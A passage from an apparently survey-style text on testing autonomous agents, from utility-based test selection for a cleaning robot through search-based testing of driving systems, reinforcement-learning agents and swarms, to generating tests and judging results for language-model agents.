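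Silveira and colleagues noticed that, with their scales, equal weights favour rooms in which the robot wastes energy, because almost every step uses energy while most steps earn cleaning points. They argue that counting leftover dirt reduces this bias.

One safeguard is to rely only on conclusions that hold for every choice of weights. The cleaner with a memory has a lower inadequacy than the reflex cleaner on both goals, so it scores better under any weighting. The cleaner that sees the whole floor beats both for the same reason. But whether the reflex cleaner is better than random actions depends on the weights, and reporting a single utility figure hides this.

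### Goals that depend on each other

A weighted sum also assumes that each goal contributes independently of the others. *Seleção de Casos de Teste para Agentes Racionais* (Silveira, Campos and Cortés, 2014), a fuller account of Thestes in Portuguese, explains this assumption with indifference curves. Each curve joins all the combinations of inadequacies that have the same utility. With a weighted sum, the curves are straight lines, so a point of energy is always worth the same number of cleaning points, however clean or dirty the floor is.

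Silveira and colleagues also allow a more flexible form:

U = u₁(−f₁) + u₂(−f₂) + …

Here the designer chooses each function u. For example, energy use could count for little until the battery is nearly empty, and for a great deal after that. The goals are still independent, because the penalty for using energy cannot depend on how much cleaning the robot has done.

That assumption is doubtful for a cleaning robot. Saving energy is useful if the robot has finished its work but worthless if it never started. The idle robot scores well because the measure gives it full credit for energy it saved by not working. A designer could avoid this by setting a minimum standard of cleanliness and comparing energy use only among robots that meet it. Nguyen's acceptance thresholds can serve this purpose.

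### What one score leaves out

A utility of 15.5 can come from inadequacies of 53 and −22, which describe a busy robot that cleans a little. It can also come from 31 and 0, which would describe a robot that uses much less energy and earns no cleaning points overall. These robots need different repairs. Thestes gives the designer the score for each goal and the full histories, but the search itself uses only the combined utility.

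The search can therefore miss some kinds of hard environment. Suppose three rooms have energy and cleaning inadequacies of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Only the third is hard on both goals. A Pareto search would keep it because neither of the other rooms dominates it, but a weighted sum never ranks it first. If the weights add up to one, the third room always scores 4, and at least one of the others scores 5 or more.

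Adding up the scores for each step can also hide a serious event. If a robot works well for 24 steps and then falls down the stairs, the fall changes the total only by the points the designer assigned to it, and a designer who did not think of stairs will have assigned none. A weighted sum suits small losses that build up, such as wasted energy, better than a single act that should fail the whole run.

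The utility also has no pass mark. Every agent has a worst room, even the cleaner that sees the whole floor, and the designer cannot tell from a score of 5.9 whether that robot is good enough to sell. The tests can rank environments for one agent or compare two agents, but someone still has to decide what score is acceptable.

### Tracing a bad score to its cause

Repairing an agent takes more than finding a room where it performs badly. *Monitoring and Diagnosis of Faults in Tests of Rational Agents* (Silveira, Campos and Cortés, 2015) describes a second program, ProMon, which goes through the worst histories step by step and compares the agent with a version of itself that has the complete state of the room.

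ProMon marks a step as faulty if the all-seeing version has an action that scores higher on one goal and no lower on the others. It also checks for mistakes listed by the designer, since the scoring table does not cover everything. For the cleaning robot, these include passing up a dirty neighbouring square and returning to a visited square for no reason.

The scoring rule again handles idleness poorly. Vacuuming a dirty square scores three more points for cleaning than idling on it, but one fewer for energy, so the rule, read strictly, would not count idling on dirt as a fault. Silveira and colleagues count it as one anyway. They are clearly right, but they rely on their own judgement rather than on the comparison of scores.

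The next step is to find which part of the agent caused the problem. ProMon distinguishes between perception, memory and the rules for choosing actions. It sends the designer conditional messages. For example, a message may say that perception is the cause if the agent's existing rules would have chosen a better action with complete information. The designer then has to judge whether the condition is true.

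In Silveira and colleagues' worked example, the reflex cleaner moves left at the fifth step although the square on its right is dirty. They blame perception, because the robot could not see that square. But the robot's rule for a clean square is to move at random, so a better sensor would change nothing unless someone also rewrote the rule. Their diagnosis therefore depends on what the designer assumes the rules could do.

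The dissertation gives fault counts for one run of each robot. ProMon found 21 faults for the random cleaner, 11 for the reflex cleaner, 10 for the one with a memory and none for the one that sees the whole floor, although that robot left three of its 11 dirty squares uncleaned. ProMon could hardly have found a fault in it, because the all-seeing version used as the standard was essentially the same program. ProMon therefore could not detect that a robot that planned its route might have cleaned more.

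An all-seeing version of the agent is easy to build in a small simulation, because the program that simulates the room already stores the dirt's location. When the agent works in a real building or on other people's computers, nobody has the complete information that such a version needs.

### Another algorithm, and a designer who takes part

Silveira also replaced the simple genetic algorithm with NSGA-II, the multi-objective algorithm that Nguyen and colleagues used. NSGA-II found rooms where each robot did worse, raising the highest utility from 15.5 to 16.9 for the reflex cleaner and from 11.7 to 13.7 for the one with a memory. The reflex cleaner still had the higher utility of the two. But each figure comes from one search, so differences of this size do not establish that NSGA-II is better.

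The comparison is also based on the weighted sum, although the main reason to use NSGA-II is to avoid choosing weights. A more suitable test would compare the range of hard rooms each algorithm returns, including rooms that are hard in different ways.

The room that NSGA-II found for the cleaner with a memory again shows the influence of the measure it was maximising, under which an almost clean room counts as one of the hardest. On average, the robot left only 2.8 squares dirty there, which accounts for 1.4 of the 13.7 points. Nearly all the rest was the penalty for moving about with almost nothing to vacuum.

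A designer who looked at that room would probably decide it was not a useful test. Ximenes (2020), in *Uma abordagem interativa para o problema de seleção de casos de teste*, extends Silveira's tools so that the designer helps select the test cases. A generator builds environments to the designer's specifications, such as the share of dirty squares, and represents them as graphs of connected places. The designer can save an interesting environment and run a different agent in it. Another program, MOA, monitors the history and indicates which module may be at fault, much as ProMon does.

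This lets the designer use knowledge that is hard to turn into weights. People can often recognise an unfair or pointless test even if they could not have written a rule against it beforehand. But a person can inspect only a small fraction of the environments that an automatic search evaluates, and may keep choosing familiar kinds of difficulty. Ximenes considers the design general enough for other environments but reports results only for the cleaning robot. Silveira's dissertation had named other tasks as the next step seven years earlier.

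### Checking histories against a user's preferences

Utility can also serve as a test oracle instead of guiding a search. *Specification and Testing of Autonomous Agents in E-Commerce Systems* (Núñez, Rodríguez and Rubio, 2005) proposed this for agents that trade on a user's behalf. The paper represents the user's preferences as a utility state machine. Each state contains a function that values what the user might own, such as money and goods, and the machine can move to a state with different preferences as trading goes on.

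The tester can build a trading partner that steers the agent into a particular state, or observe the agent as it deals with others. Either way, the tester compares the recorded history with the specification. Suppose a user values one copy of a book at €20 and a second copy at nothing. A history in which the agent buys one copy for €15 or €18 is acceptable, but one in which it pays €25 or buys a second copy violates the user's preferences.

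In the book example, the value of a second copy depends on whether the user already has one. A state machine can express this by changing the utility function after the first purchase, but Thestes's weighted sum cannot, because each goal's weight is fixed. The tester also gets a verdict on each history instead of a ranking, without having to specify one correct sequence of trades.

Someone must still state the preferences precisely in advance, which is the same problem as choosing weights and may take more work. Checking a history does not reveal which markets would be hardest for the agent. A tester could use a search like Thestes's to find difficult markets and a utility state machine to judge what the agent does in them.

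## Searching for failures in driving systems, trained agents and swarms

The evolutionary loop that rearranged a cleaning robot's surroundings can work on anything a tester can write as a list of numbers. Researchers have since applied it to roads, traffic, the starting positions of trained agents and the obstacles in front of a robot swarm. Several of these studies gave random testing the same budget as the search and counted hundreds or thousands of failures, so they compare the two methods much better than Nguyen's six runs did.

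### Roads and traffic

In *Reinforcement learning informed evolutionary search for autonomous systems testing*, Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2023) test a system that keeps a car in its lane, describing each road as a list of segments. Each segment is either a straight of 5 to 50 metres or a left or right turn of 5 to 85 degrees. One example is a 15-metre straight, followed by right turns of 60, 60 and 75 degrees and a 5-metre straight. Their road generator chooses from 25 lengths and 35 angles, which gives 95 different segments and about 10⁵⁹ possible lists of 30 segments. Many of these lists are unusable because a road has to fit on a map 200 metres square without bending too sharply or crossing itself.

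The car fails if more than 85% of it leaves the lane. The search uses NSGA-II with two objectives, bringing the car as close to failure (or as far past it) as possible and keeping the roads different from one another.

Simulating one road takes from tens of seconds to minutes, so a random starting population wastes much of that time on easy roads. Humeniuk and colleagues trained their generator on a fast substitute for the simulator, a few equations that calculate how far an idealised car strays as it follows the road. The generator then supplied part of the first population. This method found 23.6% more failures than AmbieGen and 83.2% more than Frenetic, but both are also search tools, so the figures don't show how random roads would have done. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) compared five tools for a separate problem, deciding which existing tests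 are worth simulating.

Driving on an empty road can test a car's steering but not how it reacts to other drivers. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) put one other car on a simulated two-lane highway and searched for manoeuvres that would make the tested car crash. At each of up to 40 steps, the other car can speed up, slow down, change lanes to the left or right, or carry on. That allows 5⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁷, sequences from each starting position.

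The easiest way to cause a crash is to swerve into the tested car, which reveals nothing about its faults. Humeniuk and colleagues therefore count a crash as valid only if the other car left a safe gap when it cut in or braked:

gap = (v² − u²)/10 + 0.2v + 5

Here *v* is the tested car's speed and *u* is the other car's, in metres per second. The formula assumes that both cars can brake at 5 m/s² and that the tested car reacts within 0.2 seconds. If the tested car is travelling at 30 m/s and the other car cuts in at 25 m/s, the gap must be at least 38.5 metres.

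They first train the other car by trial and error. It earns reward for coming closer than the safe gap, plus a bonus of 30 for a valid crash. After an invalid crash it receives a penalty instead, so it loses 4 points for cutting in 20 metres too close. A genetic algorithm then varies the starting lanes, positions and speeds. It replays the manoeuvres that worked, and the tested car responds afresh each time.

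With the same number of evaluations, the two stages together found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the trained adversary alone. They also produced about 20% more distinct failure patterns than a version that trained the adversary and evolved the starting conditions in parallel. The simulator is two-dimensional and gives the tested car the exact position and speed of both vehicles, so these failures come from the car's decisions rather than perception errors.

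### Pedestrians with a goal

Another way to create dangerous traffic is to add agents whose goal is to cause it. In *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2019) programmed BDI pedestrians to step in front of a car while it could still avoid them. Each test placed the pedestrians at random on the pavements of a 99-metre road. A test counted as effective if a pedestrian entered a zone just beyond the car's 12-metre stopping distance. The table gives the results for three pedestrians over 1,000 tests of each behaviour.

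| Pedestrians' behaviour | Effective tests | Computing time for the pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Move at random | 42.7% | 0.09 s |
| Walk along the pavement, cross at a random moment | 56.0% | 0.08 s |
| Walk along the pavement, cross when the car is near | 85.5% | 0.37 s |
| As above, but only the nearest pedestrian crosses | 71.7% | 0.49 s |

Making pedestrians cross when the car is near took only four more lines of code than making them cross at a random moment, and it produced twice as many effective tests as random movement. Random movement still produced more effective tests per second of the pedestrians' computing time, roughly 4.7 against 2.3. But in a realistic simulator that needs a minute for each test, an extra 0.3 seconds hardly matters, and the goal-directed pedestrians halve the number of simulations needed.

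In Chance and colleagues' tests, the simulated car drove straight ahead at constant speed and never braked, so they measured how often a test created a dangerous situation rather than how many faults it found. Their approach also requires the tester to know beforehand which situation to create.

### Agents trained by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it try actions and giving it a reward after each one, such as a point for every moment it keeps a pole balanced. Many of these agents estimate how much future reward each available action will bring. Testers can use these estimates, called Q-values, to see which situations the agent treats as similar.

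*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a program that evolves whole episodes, the histories of single runs. It cuts one episode at some state and attaches the rest of another episode that passes through an equivalent state. Two states are equivalent if each action's Q-value rounds up to the same number in both. If the agent values left and right at 41.2 and 39.7 in one state and at 41.9 and 39.1 in another, both states become (42, 40). For an agent that balances a pole on a moving cart, rounding reduced about 250,000 states to 1,035.

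STARLA's three fitness functions favour episodes with a low total reward, a high predicted chance of failure and low certainty. The prediction comes from a classifier that has learned which groups of states tend to appear in failing episodes. The classifier was right 97% of the time on the pole task. Certainty is the average difference in probability between the agent's chosen action and its second choice. When this difference is small, a slight change in the situation may change what the agent does.

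A spliced episode might never happen, so STARLA runs it to check. If the agent chooses a different action from the scripted one, STARLA shows it the scripted state instead of the actual one, and discards the episode if the agent still chooses differently. Some of the failures therefore depend on giving the agent slightly wrong information. Zolfagharian and colleagues reply that the two states were usually very similar and that real sensors are noisy too.

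With 6,941 episodes each on the pole task, STARLA found 2,861 failing episodes and random testing found 2,291, so STARLA found 25% more. On Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, STARLA found 657 and random testing found 591 in 4,448 episodes, a difference of 11%. The agents were poorly trained and failed in 33% and 13% of random episodes, respectively, and random testing easily finds failures that common.

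*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a search that explores the task before the agent is tested. The search tries actions and backs up from dead ends until it has completed the task. It marks the boundary states on the successful route, which are states where a wrong action leads to a dead end. A tester can then start the agent in or near those states.

Fuzzing, which makes many small changes to inputs to see what breaks, is simpler. *MDPFuzz*, by Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), mutates the starting state of an episode. It keeps a changed state to mutate again if the agent earns less reward or passes through unfamiliar states. Pang and colleagues reported that favouring unfamiliar states, a form of coverage, helped find more failures.

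Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in the original MDPFuzz code. In one task, the program stored references to starting states instead of copies, so the states changed during the test and the fuzzer mutated states from runs that were already over. They rewrote the method and ran 5,000 tests with each version. Fuzzing beat random testing on six of seven tasks, but the version without coverage always found at least as many failures as the full one.

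### Equal time for random testing

Comparing methods by number of tests ignores the time a guided method takes to choose them. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) instead gave five guided methods and random testing 12 hours each, and repeated each experiment five times. They chose fairly robust agents for three tasks, which were Mountain Car, a two-legged robot walking over rough ground, and driving in CARLA, a detailed city simulator. A CARLA test case is a list of 66 numbers that set the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. The fuzzers could change 63 of them.

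The comparison used an updated version of MDPFuzz. QDFuzz looks for failures that differ in behaviour, CureFuzz favours situations that a neural network predicts poorly, G-Model generates tests with a diffusion model, and SeqDivFuzz stops runs that resemble earlier ones. The table shows the average number of distinct crashes found in 12 hours.

| Method | Mountain Car | Two-legged robot | CARLA driving |
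|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

Guided methods beat random testing in only five of these 15 comparisons. MDPFuzz beat it every time, by 2%, 49% and 85%, but the 85% is a rough figure because MDPFuzz's CARLA results varied so much between runs.

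Speed explains much of the pattern. On the two-legged robot, 5.6% of QDFuzz's tests caused a crash, compared with 1.8% of random ones, but random testing ran more than three times as many tests and found more crashes overall. A CARLA test takes about 18 seconds, so the time spent choosing tests mattered little, and every method ran roughly 2,000. Guidance is therefore most likely to help when each run is slow, as long as it steers the search in a useful direction.

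In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) trained agents that failed in fewer than 0.3% of random tests, then counted how many tests each method needed to find one failure, averaged over 20 attempts. Their method requires a person to identify the hardest starting conditions, such as a cart that is already moving fast. It tests those first and otherwise spreads its tests evenly.

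| Method | Pole on a cart | Moon lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest conditions first | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

On the first two tasks, random testing beat all four existing guided methods. Every successful run on the pole task earns 500 points, so a search guided by reward cannot distinguish near failures from easy passes. On Mountain Car, MDPFuzz would be about level with random testing if the 2,000 preparatory runs that Lin and colleagues gave it were counted. Its result looks excellent because the figure of 96 tests cannot include those runs.

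Trying the hardest conditions first took 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing. This reduction came from a person's knowledge of the task, so it would be smaller wherever people misjudge what is difficult for an agent.

### Provoking failures in groups

Agents that work well alone may behave badly together, and other agents can be the most important part of a group's environment. Kidney and Denzinger (2006), in *Testing the limits of emergent behavior in MAS*, tested rescue robots that students had programmed to dig out survivors of a simulated earthquake. Two of the students' robots shared a city with two tester robots. Each tester simply followed a list of 50 actions, one per round, and a genetic algorithm evolved both lists together.

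The fitness function adds up the students' score after every round, and the algorithm searches for the lowest total. A rescue in round 5 therefore worsens a tester's fitness more than one in round 45. Some mutations change the testers' actions just before the students' robots scored, when a different action is most likely to prevent the rescue.

In two small cities, the students' robots rescued 6 and 8 survivors when alone. They rescued 5 and 6 when they shared the city with a copy of their own team, and only 2 and 1 when they shared it with the evolved testers. Whenever a tester came near, the robots gave up digging for survivors they could have freed alone, and eventually they stopped doing anything, although they had time and energy left. Each search took only about 70 simulations, or five hours. Evolution exposed this breakdown, but Kidney and Denzinger did not try random testers, which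 might have exposed it too.

*Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms* (Wei, Timmis and Alexander, 2017) compares evolved tests with random ones on flocking robots. A flocking robot steers away from neighbours that are too close, turns the way its neighbours are heading and moves towards their average position. The control program in the study followed a version of these rules, with extra ones for avoiding obstacles and reaching a goal. In each test, ten simulated robots were sent across a six-metre square containing six obstacles. Each obstacle was described by two position coordinates, a length, a width and an orientation, so the evolutionary algorithm evolved 30 numbers per test.

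The fitness function measures disorder by combining how much the robots' headings differ with the entropy of their grouping, which is zero if all ten stay together and rises as they split into more groups. A fitness of 0 means perfect flocking, and 1 means the swarm failed to arrive together in the time allowed.

Wei and colleagues sorted splits into 20 types according to the difference in speed and direction between the parts. In 8,000 simulations each, evolution produced 17 of the types and random obstacles produced nine of those 17. The result is clear, but the types are a little arbitrary, because splits at 39 and 41 degrees belong to different types even if the same weakness caused both.

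### Tests that no agent could pass

Like Nguyen's search, any search that rewards failure tends towards impossible tests, and most researchers exclude the obvious ones when they build a test. Wei and colleagues rejected any arrangement of obstacles that left no path to the goal, and Chance and colleagues ignored pedestrians who stepped out within the car's stopping distance. Such rules are easy to apply but miss some impossible tests, since a swarm may have a clear path and still be unable to follow it in the time allowed.

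Another agent passing the test is stronger evidence that the test was possible. Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if an independently trained agent succeeded in the same situation. Random tests still caused crashes that met this rule at rates of 0.9%, 1.8% and 6.6% in the three environments. The agents had failed 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of earlier random tests, so impossible tests seem to have been uncommon there. Guided searches may well produce more of them.

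The check can show that a test is solvable but not that it is impossible. If the other agent also fails, the test may be impossible, or both agents may have the same weakness, in which case the tester discards a real fault. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing ranges of starting conditions in which they had verified that even the hardest cases could be solved. The backtracking search offers a similar guarantee because it has already found a way to complete the task from each boundary state.

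In traffic, part of the difficulty is deciding who is at fault. The *Dynasto* experiments assume a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, and this affects which crashes count as valid. If the assumed time were one second, the safe gap in the example above would grow from 38.5 to 62.5 metres, and many crashes now blamed on the tested car would be blamed on the other driver.

### Many crashes, few causes

Counts of failures can also mislead because a search that has found one crash can produce hundreds of slight variations on it. Humeniuk and colleagues grouped the roughly 200 crashes of each car they tested by the sequence of events, such as cutting in and then braking, and found about 12 patterns. *DreamTest* (2026), which uses a learned model of the environment to predict which tests will fail, reports the same problem in a driving task, where a genetic algorithm kept making small changes that reproduced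 the same crash. Accurate predictions made the problem worse because they favored tests similar to that crash, and the algorithm found more varied failures when the predictions were less accurate.

Kang and colleagues counted two crashes as distinct if either the starting state or the path differed at all, which is a very low bar. When they clustered the CARLA crashes by behaviour, MDPFuzz's 291 crashes fell into just 2.0 groups on average. Random testing's 157 fell into 6.2, and G-Model's 188 into 10.4. By this measure, random testing did better than the method that found the most crashes. (Two is probably the fewest groups that the clustering can report, so MDPFuzz's crashes may all have been of one kind.)

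The usual response is to make variety an objective of the search. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, added this objective to an existing tool that had looked only for likely failures. The new version found up to 83% more unique failures for a self-driving car and up to 40% more for a parking agent. Wei and colleagues' search did not reward variety but still found more types of failure than random testing, perhaps because they combined 20 searches that each started from different obstacles.

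Variety also matters for repairs. When Kang and colleagues retrained agents on the crashes that each method had found, the methods designed for diversity brought the largest improvements. Different methods rarely found crashes from the same starting states, so a tester with a fixed budget may learn more from several short searches with different methods than from one long search.

### From the simulator to the real world

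A simulator may produce crashes that are impossible on a real road and be unable to reproduce some that happen there. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured both effects with a small physical car and a digital copy of it. They ran hundreds of matched tests on indoor tracks in four setups: full simulation, the real car driving on simulated sensor data, the real car with virtual objects inserted into its camera and depth images, and the real car with nothing simulated.

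Pure simulation understated how much real driving varies. Using the real car with simulated sensors made the movement realistic but not the sensor input. Only tests that mixed virtual objects into real images reproduced the failures that occurred in real driving. Differences in sensor input changed the car's behaviour more than differences in movement.

A simulated failure is therefore better evidence about some parts of a system than about others. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that a simulator good enough for testing a car's planning may be unsuitable for testing its perception, because shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are hard to reproduce. On that view, the *Dynasto* crashes are reasonable evidence that the tested cars made bad decisions, but they aren't evidence about the cars' cameras.

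Some simulated failures that don't occur on a real vehicle weren't reproducible in simulation either. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review, distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between simulation and the real world, from the problem of simulators giving different results when the same test is repeated. A tester can easily check for the second problem by rerunning each failing test several times in simulation before trying it on hardware.

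The search experiments described here were run only in simulation, and Wei and colleagues left physical robots to future work. They do not report what share of the evolved failures would also happen in reality. The indoor car gives only a rough idea of that share, because its tracks were a few metres across and held two stationary obstacles.

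## Generating tests and judging results for language-model agents

An algorithm can search for hard roads or rooms because a tester can write each one as a list of numbers, but a language-model agent gets its task in ordinary sentences, so almost any sentence is a possible test. The agent's actions are open-ended too. If it has a command line, for example, it can run any command. It also has no plan library for a tester to inspect, and developers usually pay for every model call in a run.

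### Agents that test other agents

Testing a language-model agent means writing an instruction, preparing an environment in which the instruction makes sense, running the agent and judging what it did. *SpecOps* (Ahmed, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides these jobs among specialised agents, all built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, starting from a short description of a feature. In the paper's worked example, the feature is replying to an email, and the agent under test is ProxyAI, a commercial agent that works through a web browser.

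1. **Writing the test.** An agent called the Test Architect drafts a test in which the inbox contains an email from David asking for quarterly projections. The instruction is to reply with "Q3 projections", and the expected result is a sent reply that contains them. A reviewing agent, the Test Analyst, notices that the projections do not exist. ProxyAI could only have given up or invented some, so its failure would have revealed nothing about whether it can reply to emails. The Test Analyst adds a step that creates the figures.
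2. **Setting up the environment.** The Infrastructure Manager makes up plausible projections, writes David's email and sends it to a real Gmail account.
3. **Running the agent.** The Engineer opens ProxyAI, types the instruction, which now includes the figures, and captures the screen whenever it changes.
4. **Checking the result.** The Investigator looks in the sent folder and finds a reply with the right projections. The Judge compares all the evidence with the expected result and reports a bug, because ProxyAI signed the email "[your name]".

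A check that a reply exists and contains the projections would have passed this email. The Judge caught the placeholder because its instructions also tell it to report anything that lowers the quality of the result. (Ahmed and colleagues give the missing name as David, but David wrote the original email and addressed it to John. A judge that made the same slip would fail a correctly signed reply.)

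SpecOps ran 99 tests on five agents that handle email, files or questions about company policy. People who reviewed the recordings confirmed 164 of the reported bugs, rejected 15 as false alarms and found 26 that the Judge had missed. So 92% of the reported bugs were real, and SpecOps caught 86% of the bugs that occurred. These figures are good, but the 86% excludes bugs that no test triggered. SpecOps also ran only one test per feature, so it could easily have missed intermittent faults. Each test took less than eight minutes and cost about $0.73 on average.

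Ahmed and colleagues also had a model write each test as a fixed script. The scripts delivered the instruction to the agent in only half of the tests, and they found 13 bugs and raised 58 false alarms. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, found no bugs. In one test, the agent under test failed to back up a folder, and AutoGPT tried to make the backup itself. Neither method is a strong baseline, since AutoGPT could not process screenshots, but AutoGPT's mistake shows why it helps to keep testing separate from the task being tested.

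### Replacing the model with fixed replies

SpecOps tests an agent from the outside, so it can report a bad email without locating the fault that caused it. Engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services also test the agent's parts. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026), Kohl, Kruse and colleagues combine three techniques from conventional software testing. They record a trace of every model call and tool call, replace the model with fixed replies where they need repeatable behaviour, and write assertions, which are rules the trace must satisfy.

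In one test of a prototype assistant for drivers, the real model receives a message from a customer giving a new phone number. The test passes if the trace contains a call that looks up the customer and another that updates the record with the correct customer ID and number. The assertions don't check the wording of the assistant's answer, so they also work when the tester translates the customer's message into German or Chinese.

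Another test starts partway through a conversation. Fixed replies stand in for the model while the assistant greets the driver, offers to scan the car, calls the tools that fetch the car's status and the customer's record, and reports that all is well. The driver then asks for winter tyres next Monday, and the real model takes over. The trace must show that the model listed the available appointments and booked the right one.

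Fixed replies let testers check the harness with ordinary software tests. When the model asks for a tool, the harness should call it with the right inputs, return the result and handle any failure. A tester can check all this quickly, for free and with the same result every time. Fixed replies can also recreate the conversation that led to a customer's complaint. The engineers similarly fake tool results to test an agent that diagnoses cloud failures. They invent results for a failure whose cause they already know, which is easier than breaking a real system.

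Fixed replies remove the model's judgement from the test. The tyre test also asserts that the assistant fetched the car's status, but a fixed reply triggered that call, so the assertion would hold however poor the real model was. A suite that used only fixed replies would still pass if a developer switched to a much worse model or garbled its instructions. Kohl and colleagues warn that a test with every component replaced shows little about how the components work together.

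The tests covered 96% of the driver assistant's code, but that code has only 136 statements, and the figure excludes decisions made inside the model. The reported benefits, faster diagnosis and earlier detection of faults, are developers' impressions, since the study did not compare projects with and without such tests.

### Deciding whether a changed agent has got worse

After changing an agent's model or instructions, a developer needs real runs to find out whether the agent still works as well. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) replaces the usual pass or fail with three verdicts. The program calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range of true success rates that fit the results. The agent passes if the whole range is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole range is below it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive". The table shows an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs when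 the required rate is 85%.

| Successful runs | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% | Pass, narrowly |

To reduce the number of runs, AgentAssay can use Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After every run, the test updates a ratio that measures how much better the results fit a worsened agent than a sound one. Suppose a sound agent succeeds 90% of the time and a worsened one 80%. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.9, and each failure by 0.2/0.1, or 2. With a 5% limit on false alarms and a 10% limit on missed declines, testing stops with a pass when the ratio falls to about 0.105 (0.10/0.95) or with a fail when it reaches 18 (0.90/0.05).

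Twenty straight successes or five straight failures are enough to reach a verdict, while mixed results take longer. By the standard formula, the test takes a little over 50 runs on average, whether the agent is sound or its success rate has fallen to 80%. A fixed-size test with the same error limits needs about 100.

In Bhardwaj's main experiment, with four models and three kinds of task, the reported saving was larger, from 100 runs to 22. But every agent succeeded in every run, so there was no decline to detect. The formula requires 22 straight successes to rule out a fall from 100% to 90%, which would explain why the test always stopped there. The experiment therefore shows how many runs the method saves when an agent has not got worse, but not how reliably it detects a decline.

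AgentAssay can also turn each trace into a "fingerprint", a list of numbers such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. Comparing fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while comparing success rates detected none. The success rates were all 100%, so these were changes in behaviour rather than quality, and an agent that now gives shorter answers may have improved. Bhardwaj also reports a saving of 100% from analysing stored traces instead of running the agent. This works for questions about the old version, but a new version has no stored traces until somebody runs it, as the paper acknowledges.

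### Fuzzing tools and frameworks

Sometimes an agent fails because a tool's description misleads the model. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) looks for such cases. In one example, a map-search tool rejects any query of 100 characters or more, but its description does not mention a limit. ToolFuzz first tries inputs directly on the tool until one causes an error, here a long string of addresses. A model then writes a natural request containing that input, and ToolFuzz gives the request to the agent. If the tool fails again, ToolFuzz has found a request that a user might make and the agent cannot handle.

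To find wrong answers that cause no error, ToolFuzz sends the agent several requests with the same meaning. A search for a supermarket in San Jose returned ten results, but searches for a grocery store or a food market returned none. This happened because the example code sends queries that mention a supermarket to a search of buildings, but sends the other two to a search of natural features. ToolFuzz reports a problem only if the agent gives the tool different inputs, the tool returns different outputs, and a model also judges the answer implausible.

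Comparing related requests in this way, called metamorphic testing, lets the tester detect some errors without knowing the right answer. On 32 widely used tools and 35 new ones, ToolFuzz found 20 times as many failing requests as asking a model to write difficult requests did.

Faults can also lie in frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build harnesses. In *LogicHunter*, Long, Zhao and Wang (2026) test the popular frameworks LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI. Their program writes code that uses a framework in permitted but extreme ways, and adds assertions about what should happen. One test stored the same fact twice in a LlamaIndex database that should keep only one copy. The database kept both because it saved facts as one type of Python object and searched for duplicates using another, and Python never treats objects of the two types as equal.

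LogicHunter found 40 new bugs, of which developers confirmed 30 and fixed 26. Eight caused an unexpected error message, and the other 32 silently produced wrong results. Four existing test generators reported none. These are ordinary code faults, so this part of an agent is in principle no harder to test than other software. An agent could still plan badly if a faulty database stores a fact several times, because that fact may look better supported than it is.

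### What a guided search optimises

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for security flaws that appear only when an agent combines tools, for example by downloading a file, saving it and running it. Random requests seldom lead an agent to use a particular series of tools, so ChainFuzzer analyses the tools' code to find dangerous operations, then works backwards to list the chains of tools that could lead to them.

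For each chain, ChainFuzzer writes a request, runs the agent and compares the trace with the chain. If the agent departs from the chain, ChainFuzzer uses the trace to identify the cause, such as a missing file or a mismatched name, and rewrites the request. This raised the share of chains that the agent could be made to follow from 27% to 95%. In 20 applications with 998 tools, Wu and colleagues confirmed 365 flaws, 302 of which needed more than one tool.

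This search tries to make the agent's behaviour match a chosen sequence of tools as closely as possible. It brings the agent into a rare situation, and a separate oracle then checks whether anything went wrong. AgentAssay has a method for ordinary tasks that instead aims for coverage, meaning how much of the agent the tests have exercised. It measures coverage in five respects, including the tools used, the paths taken and the extreme values given to tools, then writes a new request to raise the lowest measure.

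Neither measure shows how close the agent came to failing, whereas the distance to the nearest obstacle did in Nguyen's search for collisions. It is less clear what to measure for an agent that issues refunds, because paying the wrong customer is just as bad when the two customers have similar names. A tester could score how many of the required steps the agent completed, but would then have to choose weights, as the designer of a cleaning robot does.

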